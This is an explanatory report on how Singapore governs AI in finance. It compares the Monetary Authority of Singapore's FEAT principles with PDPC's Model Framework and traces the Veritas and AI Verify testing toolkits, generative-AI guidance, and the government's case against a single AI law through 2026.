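# The Monetary Authority of Singapore and Singapore's National AI Governance

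## The agencies and their first AI principles, 2018 to 2020

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies must follow older laws that apply whatever technology they use, and public agencies have been adding guidance on AI since 2018. The guidance that matters most to a bank or an insurer comes from two sources. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and regulates the whole financial industry, including banks, insurers, fund managers and payment companies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) write guidance for every sector of the economy. MAS issued its first AI principles in November 2018, and PDPC followed in January 2019. Both sides later added testing tools, and MAS issued formal guidelines in October 2026.

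Officials usually say that PDPC sets a national baseline and MAS adds guidance for the financial sector. The accuracy of this description depends on what each agency can require firms to do and on what the two sets of principles contain.

### The agencies and their ministers

In practice, PDPC is the name under which IMDA administers the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), Singapore's data protection law. Section 5 of the PDPA designates IMDA as the commission, according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). People credit the same document to either one. For example, Li (2021), in webinar slides on AI regulation, lists PDPC's framework as IMDA's.

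Different ministers are responsible for the two lines of guidance. S Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, signed the forewords to PDPC's AI framework, and his ministry (now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information) answered for it in Parliament. The Prime Minister, who is also Minister for Finance, is responsible for MAS. MAS's deputy chairman, Chee Hong Tat, presented a securities bill to Parliament on the Prime Minister's behalf on 7 May 2026, according to the regulatory news feed *Live Updates*.

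### What each agency can compel

The PDPA binds almost every private organisation that collects, uses or discloses personal data, including banks, and PDPC enforces it. Under an earlier text of the Act, which Proteus-Cyber reproduces, if an organisation breaks the data protection rules, the commission can give it whatever directions the commission thinks fit to ensure compliance. The Act does not cover AI models that use no personal data.

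MAS has more levels of instruments, and the compliance website AML-CFT reproduces its classification of them. Acts of Parliament, such as the Banking Act, and the regulations under them have the force of law. Directions, the next level, are also binding. A directive usually binds one institution, while a notice binds a whole class, such as all banks or all life insurers. MAS can make breach of a direction a criminal offence.

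Guidelines are weaker. They set out principles or best practice, and a firm that ignores one commits no offence and pays no civil penalty, but MAS may consider how well the firm has observed them when it assesses the firm's risk. *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes MAS's guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk the same way. Because MAS supervises banks year after year, this indirect pressure probably matters much more than the phrase "not legally binding" suggests.

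PDPC has no such means of getting firms to follow its AI guidance. Its advisory guidelines and guides do not bind the commission or anyone else, according to Global CBPR Forum's *SG Global CBPR Enforcement Mapping*, a document on how Singapore enforces privacy rules. Its AI framework is voluntary, and firms can adapt it. The one inducement PDPC offers is that adopting the framework helps a firm show that it handles data accountably, as expected under the PDPA.

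Section 4(6) of the PDPA deals with conflicts between that Act and other rules (Singapore Statutes Online, *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, 2012). Under paragraph (a), the data protection rules do not affect any right or obligation that arises "by or under the law", except that a contract is no excuse for breaking them. Under paragraph (b), the provisions of "other written law" prevail over the data protection rules to the extent of any inconsistency.

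PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Key Concepts in the PDPA* (2017) illustrates paragraph (b) with the example of a bank. The Banking Act permits a bank to disclose customer information for certain listed purposes. If the PDPA would require the customer's consent for one of those disclosures, the Banking Act prevails. The PDPA still applies to disclosures for any other purpose.

MAS guidelines do not appear to count as written law. PDPC takes its definition from Singapore's Interpretation Act, which covers the Constitution, Acts and ordinances, and subsidiary legislation, but not guidelines. Paragraph (a) does not cover guidelines either, because PDPC reads it as protecting legal obligations, such as those in licences or in regulatory directives under written law, and a MAS guideline creates no legal obligation. This is an inference from the definitions, since PDPC does not discuss MAS guidelines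 by name here. MAS lists its notices separately from subsidiary legislation, which leaves some doubt about whether paragraph (b) covers them, but they are binding under an Act, so paragraph (a) should. A bank could therefore probably rely on a MAS notice that requires it to use data in a way the PDPA would otherwise restrict, but it could not rely on a guideline.

### MAS's FEAT principles

MAS began by forming a committee to write a guide to the ethical use of AI and data analytics. Its members included DBS, OCBC Bank, the insurer Allianz, the stock exchange SGX and the telecoms company SingTel, according to Finextra's *Singapore's MAS preps guidelines for ethical use of AI and data analytics*, which reported that the committee would seek the industry's views in the second quarter and finish the guide by the end of the year. On 12 November 2018, MAS published the committee's principles to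 promote fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The committee's co-chairs were MAS's chief data officer, David Hardoon, and Hsieh Fu Hua of the firm PrimePartners, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018). *Meet FEAT* (2018), by lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, reported that the principles were believed to be the first of their kind issued by a central bank or financial regulator.

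There are 14 principles, which the International Telecommunication Union reprints in full in ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*. They cover decisions that a firm makes with AI or with data analytics more broadly. One from each heading gives the flavour:

- Fairness (four principles): a firm can justify its use of personal attributes as inputs to these decisions.
- Ethics (two principles): a firm holds these decisions to at least the ethical standards that it applies to human ones.
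- Accountability (five principles): a firm answers for the models it gets from outside as well as those it develops itself.
- Transparency (three principles): a firm explains clearly, to any customer who asks, what data it used to make a decision about that customer and how the data affected the outcome.

MAS left the difficult terms undefined. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), a briefing for financial firms published a month later, pointed out that MAS neither defined "justified" nor set criteria for it. A bank that wanted to use age in a credit model had to decide for itself what would justify doing so and write that into its internal rules.

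The principles had little legal standing. MAS described them as guidance and told firms they were not prescriptive, as OpenGov Asia reported. It also published them among its monographs and information papers, which its classification of regulatory instruments does not include. In 2018 the FEAT principles therefore ranked formally below a MAS guideline. Firms still had reason to take them seriously because MAS was also their supervisor. PwC advised its clients to read them as a rough blueprint for regulation that MAS had yet to design.

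### PDPC's Model Framework

PDPC worked on its own text over the same months. It issued a discussion paper on AI and personal data in June 2018, adapted it into the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, and released the first edition on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The second edition followed on 21 January 2020.

Two guiding principles run through both editions. The first is that organisations should make their AI decision-making explainable, transparent and fair. PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve any of these perfectly and asks firms to try. The second is that AI should be human-centric, with people's well-being and safety as the primary considerations in its design and use. PDPC did not set out to write new ethics. It wanted to turn principles already in circulation into things a company could do, and most of the document is practical advice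 in four areas:

- internal governance, meaning who in the company is responsible for AI and how it controls the risks
- how much human involvement a decision needs
- operations, including the quality of data and the testing and upkeep of models
- communication with customers and other stakeholders

The advice on human involvement comes closest to a method. A firm first sets its commercial objectives for the AI system and weighs them against the risks. It then rates the probability and severity of harm to the person or organisation affected by the decision as high or low, and places the decision on a two-by-two grid. It uses the grid to choose among three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human over the loop, the system runs under supervision, and a person can take control when something goes wrong.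 With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it. The firm reviews its choice regularly.

PDPC's example is an online shop that recommends food to its customers. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop. PDPC lists other factors a firm might weigh, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. It notes that having a person in the loop would not be feasible in high-speed financial trading.

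The grid helps a firm order its thinking but does little to resolve difficult cases. PDPC gives no scale for either axis, lets the meaning of "harm" vary by sector, and admits that the food example is simple. Lending is a harder case. In the first edition, PDPC said that an automated medical diagnosis affects a person more than the processing of a bank loan does. In the second, it replaced the bank loan with a product recommendation, without giving a reason in its summary of changes. PDPC's guidance still goes further than MAS's. None of the 14 FEAT principles specifies how much human involvement a decision needs, although MAS did want firms to match their controls to the materiality of the decision, according to PwC's summary.

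The second edition came with an Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, which IMDA and PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Companies use the guide to compare their governance processes with the Model Framework. PDPC also published a compendium of cases from companies that had adopted similar practices. Software for testing AI systems, such as MAS's Veritas toolkit and IMDA's AI Verify, came later.

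### One refused loan, two texts

Both texts include provisions that could help an applicant whose loan application is turned down by a bank's AI system. These provisions differ more in how firm they are than in substance.

| What the applicant wants | FEAT principles (2018) | Model Framework (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| To know that the bank uses AI | The bank discloses it proactively, as part of general communication | PDPC encourages the bank to give general information about its use of AI |
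| To know why the bank refused | On request, the bank explains what data it used, how the data affected the decision and what consequences may follow | The bank develops a policy on what to explain and when, which can include the reasons for a specific decision |
| To change the result | The bank provides channels for enquiries, appeals and reviews, and considers verified new information from the applicant | The bank considers offering a review, with a human reviewer where a fully automated decision may have a material effect |

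PDPC gives the example of a refused loan. It suggests that a lender might warn people that their credit rating could lead other lenders to refuse them too, and tell them that better evidence of creditworthiness could reverse the decision. This example and the idea of a human reviewer are more concrete than anything in MAS's 14 principles. But PDPC words its guidance as suggestions, using phrases such as "can consider" and "are encouraged", whereas MAS wrote its principles as statements of what a firm does.

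Both texts leave gaps. PwC complained that MAS gave very little guidance on what an appeal channel should look like, when an appeal should succeed or how detailed a review should be. PDPC suggests that firms apply the same standard of disclosure to AI decisions as to human ones, which is useful if a bank already explains its refusals but requires very little of a bank whose loan officers never gave reasons. Neither text gives the applicant a legal right to an explanation. PwC noted that people in the European Union had similar transparency rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, which is binding law.

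### A baseline that came second

Since January 2019, PDPC has described the Model Framework as "a baseline set of considerations and measures" for organisations in any sector, which particular sectors may add to or adapt. The introduction to the first edition does not mention MAS's principles, although MAS had published them ten weeks earlier.

In the second edition of the Model Framework, PDPC added that it encourages public agencies to adapt the framework for their sectors and will collaborate with them. It named the FEAT principles as an example of sector guidance and warned that adopting the Model Framework does not by itself make a firm compliant with such guidance. The 14 FEAT principles do not mention PDPC, and MAS issued them in November 2018, before PDPC had published the Model Framework.

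Leon Perera, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government was considering binding regulations on AI. On 4 March 2020 the communications ministry replied that it had no immediate plans for new laws, and that PDPC works with sectoral regulators such as MAS on guidance "that is in line with PDPC's Model Framework" (MCI, 2020). It gave the FEAT principles as an example.

The MAS principles and PDPC's Model Framework both ask for fairness, transparency and someone in charge, and a firm would struggle to find a point where they conflict. But MAS cannot have built its principles on the Model Framework, which did not yet exist. It may have drawn on PDPC's discussion paper of June 2018, which already called for explainable, transparent and fair decisions. The foreword to the Model Framework's first edition also traces it to efforts by Singapore's "policy makers and regulators" to find a common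 approach, which suggests that the agencies were talking to each other. Most likely, the two agencies wrote in parallel during 2018, and PDPC arranged the results into layers afterwards.

Some of the influence on record ran from finance to the national text. In June 2019 the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a volunteer group of data scientists, AI researchers, academics and others, answered PDPC's call for comments on the first edition. Its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) supported the idea of baseline guidance but used the FEAT principles to show where the baseline fell short. The group found PDPC's guiding principles too brief and recommended breaking each into parts with examples, as MAS had done. It generalised MAS's rule that AI decisions should meet at least the ethical standards of human ones. It also objected to PDPC's exclusion of companies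 whose off-the-shelf software "happens to now incorporate AI", citing MAS's principle that firms are accountable for models they obtain from outside.

PDPC did not take up the first or the last of these in its second edition, which kept the guiding principles about as short as before and still excluded off-the-shelf packages. PDPC does advise firms that buy AI systems to get enough information from their suppliers. If a vendor's update adds AI to a package a bank already uses, the bank is accountable for the model under the financial-sector FEAT principles, but the general Model Framework is not meant for that case.

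The group also raised a problem with voluntary guidance in general. The Model Framework's measures take time and money, and a company is less likely to adopt them if it thinks its rivals are ignoring them and rushing to market. The group proposed that PDPC convene meetings where companies could show one another that they intended to comply. MAS was better placed to address the problem because it supervises the competing banks and can ask each of them the same question. A completed PDPC self-assessment might help a bank prepare its answer but, given PDPC's own warning, would not show that the bank had met the FEAT principles.

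## Testing tools and handbooks, 2019 to 2026

In 2018, a bank that accepted all 14 FEAT principles still had no agreed way to check whether a credit model was fair. MAS began to address this in 2019 with Veritas, a consortium of financial and technology firms that develops testing methods for AI. IMDA followed in 2022 with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit for any sector. Developers combined the Veritas and AI Verify toolkits in 2025. By then MAS and IMDA had started separate work on generative AI.

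### Veritas

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced the consortium in *MAS partners financial industry to create framework for responsible use of AI*. Corneille (2021) reported in *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative* that members had produced a method for assessing fairness in only two uses of AI, credit risk scoring and customer marketing.

By February 2022 the consortium had 27 members and had published five white papers on the four FEAT headings, according to the MAS announcement carried by Mondo Visione. Standard Chartered, HSBC and the technology firm Truera wrote the transparency method and applied it to credit scoring and marketing. UOB, AXA and Accenture did the same for ethics and accountability in customer marketing and insurance fraud detection. Accenture and Bank of China built version 1.0 of an open-source toolkit, which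 automated only the fairness measurements.

Version 2.0 followed in June 2023, when the consortium had 31 members. MAS said this version improved the fairness method and added methods for ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023). The analyses listed on the software's download page, PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, cover only a model's performance, fairness or transparency. Firms presumably assess ethics and accountability with the checklists, since neither is easy to reduce to a calculation.

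Seven institutions (BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB) piloted Veritas by building its methods into their internal controls. The lessons MAS announced were that a firm needs one responsible-AI framework that works in every country where it operates, should match its controls to the risk of each use, and has to train its staff. In a separate trial, the reinsurer Swiss Re assessed the transparency of a model used in underwriting and reported that transparency could bring additional value to both customers and insurers. MAS announced this favourable conclusion from a consortium member without any measurement, such as whether customers understood their decisions better.

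### Measuring fairness in a credit model

The following example is invented, but the fairness measure is one that the Veritas toolkit contains. A bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. Among the applicants who would repay, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. The model approves 720 of the first and 150 of the second. The measure, equal opportunity, compares the approval rates of people who would repay:

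- Group A: 720 / 800 = 90%
- Group B: 150 / 200 = 75%
- Gap: 15 percentage points

The bank refuses 10% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 25% of those in group B, so a creditworthy applicant in group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused.

The toolkit lets the bank decide whether a 15-point gap is too large, so the model in the example would pass with a tolerance of 20 points but fail with a tolerance of 10. In the sample code for *veritastool* on PyPI, the user chooses equal opportunity as the measure, names sex and marital status as the attributes to check, marks the privileged group, sets a fairness threshold and declares how significant the decision's impact is.

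Choosing the measure also requires judgement. Equal opportunity ignores applicants who would default, so a model can do well on it while approving far more bad loans in one group than in the other. The bank must also supply the true outcomes, which is difficult in lending because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In practice, the figure of 50 creditworthy people refused in group B would be an estimate.

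Version 2.0 can look for the variables that contribute to a bias and offers three methods of reducing it. To bring group B up to 90%, the bank would have to approve 30 more of that group's creditworthy applicants. A lower cut-off score for group B might achieve this, but it would probably also let in some people who default. It would also mean treating applicants differently because of their group, which the bank should justify under the FEAT principles. The bank can use the toolkit to measure how each choice affects accuracy, but it still has to justify the one it makes.

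### AI Verify and its Foundation

IMDA and PDPC launched an early version of AI Verify in May 2022 for companies to try. Ten organisations had already tested it or commented on it, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). Two of them, DBS and Standard Chartered, also worked on Veritas.

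AI Verify covers 11 principles, but its software tests only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. To test robustness, the software alters the input data and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. For all 11 principles, a company works through a checklist and records its evidence. For transparency, the evidence might be an internal policy on what the company tells consumers about its AI systems. Version 2.0 of the toolkit tracks 85 criteria across 11 checklists, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*.

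Like Veritas, AI Verify lets users set the standard. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) makes clear that the toolkit does not pass or fail systems. The toolkit helps a company check its own claims about a system, and the ministry warned at the launch that a tested system could still be biased or unsafe.

In June 2023 IMDA released the code as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. IMDA wholly owns the Foundation, a non-profit company, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. Seven premier members set its direction: IMDA itself, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Aicadium belongs to the state investor Temasek, but neither MAS nor any bank was among the seven. DBS joined as one of more than 50 general members, and UBS had shown interest in the earlier pilot, according to IMDA's announcement in Microsoft's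 *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*. IMDA had designed the software so that anyone could add a toolkit for a particular sector, such as finance, as a plugin.

### Joining the two toolkits

In February 2022, before AI Verify was public, MAS said it was working with IMDA and PDPC to include the Veritas toolkit in PDPC's testing framework. The AI Verify Foundation, MAS and the testing firm Resaro launched the combined toolkit at an event in Singapore on 29 April 2025 (date from the Foundation's events list).

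AI Verify, MAS Veritas and Resaro rebuilt Veritas as a plugin for AI Verify, according to the plugin's download page, AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*. A bank can convert its old Veritas results to the new format and fill in the Veritas checklists alongside AI Verify's own. At the launch, Resaro showed that installation took less than two minutes, down from 15, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond*. The public release came after the event.

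Some of the merged tests duplicate each other. AI Verify already measured "true positive rate parity", which compares the same approval rates as the equal opportunity measure. Both toolkits also draw partial dependence plots, which show how a model's predictions change as one input varies. Veritas mainly adds material for finance, with worked examples for credit scoring, marketing and insurance underwriting, and checklists for the FEAT principles.

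The Veritas plugin is for traditional machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applicants from a table of data. A bank cannot use it to test whether a chatbot invents facts.

There is little evidence that banks use the combined toolkit. According to the AI Verify Foundation's event listing, *Veritas, AI Verify, And Beyond*, 83 people attended the launch, and the organisers said they had merged the two toolkits at the community's request. The seven institutional pilots came before the merger. The last standalone version of Veritas listed on piwheels' *veritastool* page dates from April 2023, which suggests that the developers did little upkeep in the two years before the launch. There appears to be no public count of financial institutions using the combined version, and the FEAT principles do not require them to use it.

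Since the merger, a subsidiary of IMDA has maintained the software that contains MAS's testing method. MAS, as supervisor, still decides how much weight to give a bank's test report.

### Separate guidance on generative AI

MAS and IMDA had started on generative AI well before the merger. In June 2023 IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper that identified six risks: mistakes, loss of privacy, disinformation and cyber threats, copyright disputes, bias, and a failure to reflect human values. It proposed six areas for policy. In May 2024 IMDA and the Foundation turned this into the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which has nine dimensions, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Six of them correspond to the areas in the discussion paper:

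- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- testing and assurance
- research on safety and alignment
- AI for the public good

The other three are incident reporting, security and content provenance, which means showing where a piece of content came from.

MAS worked with banks and technology companies through Project MindForge. In November 2023 its first phase produced a risk framework for generative AI in banking, with seven areas of risk:

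- accountability and governance
- monitoring and stability
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and bias
- legal and regulatory matters
- ethics and impact
- cyber and data security

Both frameworks cover accountability and security. The national framework's advice on content provenance and the public good would be less useful to a bank, because it concerns model developers and governments more than lenders. MindForge keeps all four FEAT headings, so a bank that had organised its controls around FEAT could extend them to generative AI without starting again.

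The second phase of MindForge moved from naming risks to managing them. In March 2026 a group of 24 firms issued the *AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook*, which supports the guidelines MAS had proposed and would finalise that October. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia refers readers to the handbook in its summary of a set of generative AI guardrails for banks. An Excel tool lists the guardrails, the stage of a system's life at which each applies and the controls a bank could adopt. Two case studies deal with extracting and summarising documents and with writing code.

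The MindForge handbook and the national framework are both voluntary, but a bank has more reason to study the handbook because it supports guidelines from the bank's own supervisor.

### Testing an anti-money-laundering assistant

IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. The participants came from ten industries, including finance.

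According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the organisers set rules to keep the tests realistic. Each application had to be live or about to go live. An outside firm had to test the whole application, including the data and software around the language model, and examine what the system did rather than whether the company followed the right procedures. The teams ran most of the tests in March and April, and the organisers published the findings on 29 May 2025.

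The financial case concerned FinMate, an assistant that the software company Tookitaki built for staff who investigate possible money laundering. FinMate writes a summary of each alert and answers investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how Resaro tested both functions.

To test the summaries, Resaro created artificial alerts with known facts, such as names, dates and amounts. FinMate summarised the alerts, and a language model extracted the key facts from each summary. Resaro then compared these with the original facts to calculate precision, the share of facts in the summary that are correct, and recall, the share of the original facts that the summary includes. An investigator needs both because a fully accurate summary can still omit the suspicious payment.

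The 400 alerts consisted of 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 that Resaro had deliberately corrupted with errors such as misspelt names and negative ages. Another 300 questions tested the chatbot. Some were attempts at misuse, such as requests for another customer's personal information or for tips on closing alerts automatically.

Testing FinMate took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's. Computing and models cost only about 290 Singapore dollars, partly because access to a model service was free, so most of the expense of such a test is skilled labour. Resaro had to write its own software to extract facts because FinMate's answers had no consistent structure, and invent realistic data because no client data was available.

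The case study contains no precision or recall scores. Resaro said in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that its testing helped to catch invented facts and to confirm that the controls against misuse were "airtight". Without scores, a bank cannot check that claim or compare FinMate with a rival product. Resaro says that it also sells testing services and is a premier member of the Foundation. Tookitaki ran FinMate in its own test environment, so a bank that bought the product would still need to try it on the bank's own alerts. Under the FEAT principles, the bank would be accountable for the result even though it had bought the software.

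Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail a test for invented facts depending on the instructions an application gave it and the setting in which it was used. A bank therefore learns little about its own application from a good score for the underlying model. The organisers drew a similar lesson from the whole pilot. They also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board.

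IMDA used the pilot's findings in a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications. The consultation version covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and attacks by hostile users (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next*). The AI Verify Foundation has since opened a permanent scheme that pairs companies with testers and has begun to accredit testing firms.

For traditional machine learning, IMDA's side directly reused MAS's work by incorporating the Veritas code and checklists into AI Verify. The links on generative AI are looser. Resaro and Tookitaki presented their case to a financial audience at the Veritas launch, but the Foundation's invitation described this line of testing as "non-industry specific". The two sides have also worked on some of the same tasks. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* reports that 15 of the pilot's 17 applications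 summarised text and 12 extracted data from documents. One of the two case studies that accompany the guardrails for banks covers these tasks too. A bank building a document summariser could use the guardrails to choose its controls and IMDA's Starter Kit to test whether they work, but it would have to match the two sets of advice itself.

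## National strategy and the choice against a single AI regulator, 2019 to 2026

Singapore announced its first National AI Strategy in November 2019. Under the strategy and its later versions, MAS has also taken on promoting AI in the industry it supervises. Since then, members of Parliament have asked whether the country needs a general AI law or a single AI regulator. The government has so far relied on existing laws, voluntary frameworks and sectoral regulators.

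### Finance in the national strategy

The five national projects in the 2019 strategy covered freight, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance. Finance was included through Veritas, MAS's first contribution to the strategy, which it announced that month. Veritas was a way to check AI systems rather than a programme to spread their use.

The National AI Programme in Finance followed in November 2021. According to the news report *Singapore launches national AI schemes*, MAS led it with the government's National AI Office. The two would provide funding, government data and experts to help financial institutions develop and use AI, with sustainable finance as one focus. They also wanted sound AI governance to make society more willing to accept the technology.

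Version 2.0 of the strategy, from December 2023, covered ten areas, including talent, data and computing power. One was a "trusted environment", under which the government would update regulations where needed. The government revised its priorities in all ten areas on 20 May 2026. The revision describes the new National AI Missions, which aim to transform financial services, advanced manufacturing, connectivity and healthcare. Together these sectors produced about 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025.

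Only one of the ten priorities is mainly about governing AI. Under it, the government promises to strengthen "layered AI governance". The government does not define "layered", but its examples suggest frameworks for all sectors, with added guidance from sectoral regulators. It also plans to deepen sector-specific risk management, because AI risks vary by context. It says healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure each require "domain expertise and ownership".

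In 2020 PDPC presented sector guidance as an addition to its own baseline. By 2026 the government was treating finance as a field whose regulator should take "ownership" of the AI risks, and it wanted governance to come "not only through central digital policy". This change gives MAS no new legal power, but it weakens any argument that MAS should simply adapt IMDA's texts.

The government says it will regulate or legislate "where necessary and effective", but that it has found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks and sectoral guidance. It will also assess the need for "horizontal" legislation, meaning one AI law for all sectors. This is not much of a shift, since *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the civil service journal ETHOS, contained nearly the same commitment 16 months earlier.

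### The National AI Council and the Roundtable

The two lines of work meet at the highest level in the National AI Council, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced on 12 February 2026 and chairs. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) lists six other members, all ministers. Three of the seven members have a role in MAS. Gan Kim Yong is its chairman, Chee Hong Tat its deputy chairman, and Wong the minister responsible for it. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, is responsible for IMDA.

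The Council directs the national strategy, commissions missions in priority sectors and will "unlock regulations and resources" to speed up AI solutions. Wong could presumably use it to settle a disagreement between MAS and IMDA. But its announced functions do not include writing rules for AI or checking that the agencies' guidance is consistent, and "unlock regulations" sounds more like removing obstacles than adding safeguards.

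Officials coordinate guidance at a lower level through an AI Governance Roundtable and other platforms, according to ETHOS. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) and IMDA ask other agencies to report new AI problems so that the government can keep "a consistent regulatory baseline". They also offer to support agencies that write guidelines for their own sectors. The article includes requests for feedback and participation, but nothing in it suggests that IMDA can make MAS change its guidance.

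### The finance missions and the Future of Finance Institute

In May 2026 the government described the aims for finance loosely: fighting financial crime, building financial management tools and piloting new cross-border payments. Gan announced three more definite missions at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November, as reported by Chiang (2026), in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*:

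- **Financial crime.** A scam victim's money can pass through several banks within minutes, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain. Five banks are already pooling transaction data in a trial so that AI models can find patterns across them. MAS will begin a design study in early 2027, which will cover how to govern and run a permanent system.
- **Lending to small businesses.** AI companies will test whether richer data can give lenders a fuller picture of a small firm's creditworthiness. They will use synthetic data, meaning artificial records made to resemble real ones.
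- **Payments by AI agents.** Firms will test agents that make transactions for users within set limits. Gan said that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for what agents do on their behalf.

MAS runs the trial on financial crime jointly with the police and GovTech, the government's technology agency, and the models help human investigators spot suspicious transactions earlier, according to Teo (2026), in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo*. A permanent system will need a clear legal basis for sharing customers' data, which an MAS guideline probably could not provide because guidelines do not override the PDPA.

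Much of the practical work falls to the Future of Finance Institute, which Gan announced at the bankers' association dinner on 25 June 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026). It deals first with AI and tokenisation, the representation of assets as digital tokens. Xinhua's *Singapore launches institute to drive AI finance innovation* (2026) lists four activities: sharing cases and guidance, coordinating joint projects, running sandboxes (controlled settings for testing new technology) and issuing toolkits, some of them for AI risk management. The institute builds on earlier MAS schemes such as PathFin.ai, a platform with more than 200 participants, according to Singapore Law Watch.

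The institute began work on 3 November. Two weeks later, it and MAS announced projects to support the missions, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). An AI Innovation Arena will give developers synthetic data, at first for work on financial crime. An Agentic Money Sandbox will let financial institutions test how agents conduct transactions with digital money. The institute will also work with Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research on speech-to-text software, which firms could use to monitor compliance in real time.

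### Promoter and supervisor

MAS now funds and organises the use of AI by the banks it supervises. In August 2026 it committed S$220 million to a financial technology scheme with a track for AI adoption, according to CNA's *MAS commits S$220 million to accelerate innovation in the fintech sector* (2026).

Officials think the two roles support each other. ETHOS argues that Singapore need not choose between innovation and safety, because well-designed controls give firms clear conditions for innovating. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said the institute would "accelerate innovation and support safe adoption of new technologies". In practice, helping to run trials of payment agents can show MAS which limits work before it writes them into guidance.

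A regulator may go easy on a technology it has spent years encouraging. Yip Hon Weng, a member of Parliament, raised a related point in January 2024 when he asked whether the government would focus on strengthening regulation before implementing version 2.0 of the national strategy. MCI (2024) answered that it expected firms to deploy AI responsibly and described its approach as practical and risk-based.

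Formally, MAS keeps policy and regulation while the institute works with the industry, but their leadership overlaps. MAS sits on the institute's board alongside financial firms, technology firms and academics. The institute's interim chief executive, Alan Lim, still heads MAS's financial infrastructure and AI office, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*.

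The conflict looks manageable for now because Lim's office, judging by its title, does not inspect banks, and the institute's first projects are mostly controlled trials. The problem would grow if banks began to cite the institute's risk toolkits as evidence of good practice, because MAS would then be assessing banks on their use of tools it had helped to issue. IMDA has a similar double role, since it promotes the digital economy and, as PDPC, enforces the PDPA.

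### The government's case against one AI law

He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked on 21 April 2023 whether the government was reviewing its approach, given the rules then proposed in the European Union and China. She also asked which areas it would regulate first, and when. MCI (2023) did not name an area or give a date. It pointed to AI Verify and to the Model Framework, which it said companies including DBS and HSBC had adopted.

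That July, Tin Pei Ling, a member of the governing party, asked about a new body to regulate AI. MCI (2023) replied that AI was becoming a general-purpose technology with uses in many sectors, so the government could not adopt "a one-size-fits-all approach" or anticipate every risk. It listed the work of IMDA and PDPC but did not mention MAS, although the ministry had cited MAS's FEAT principles in its 2020 reply. When Louis Chua asked in November what would follow the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, MCI (2023) referred him to its earlier answers.

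The ETHOS article makes the fullest version of the case. It warns that laws passed too early may not work and says regulation must be practical and enforceable. It adds that existing laws already cover many harms, whether or not they involve AI. For example, the government can order corrections to false news online, and employers are responsible for biased outcomes in their workplaces even when an AI model produced them. Where a law has a gap, the article favours amending it, as Singapore did when it made "sextortion" a specific offence. In her speech on finance in May 2026, Teo added that prescriptive rules might fall behind the technology or slow innovation. She preferred an approach based on the four FEAT headings.

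A single AI regulator would need expertise in banking, medicine and transport that MAS and its counterparts already have. That is a reason not to create one, but it doesn't rule out a general AI law, because Parliament could pass such a law and leave each sectoral regulator to enforce it. The EU's AI Act does roughly this for finance, where national financial supervisors generally oversee banks' high-risk AI. The better arguments against a general law are that it might come too early and that existing laws may be enough, and both depend on how AI develops.

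The government gave its clearest account of when it would regulate on 7 July 2026. Alex Yeo had quoted the phrase "where necessary and effective" and asked what risk factors or thresholds lay behind it. MDDI (2026) named three considerations:

- how people deploy the technology
- the nature of the harm it may cause
- whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively

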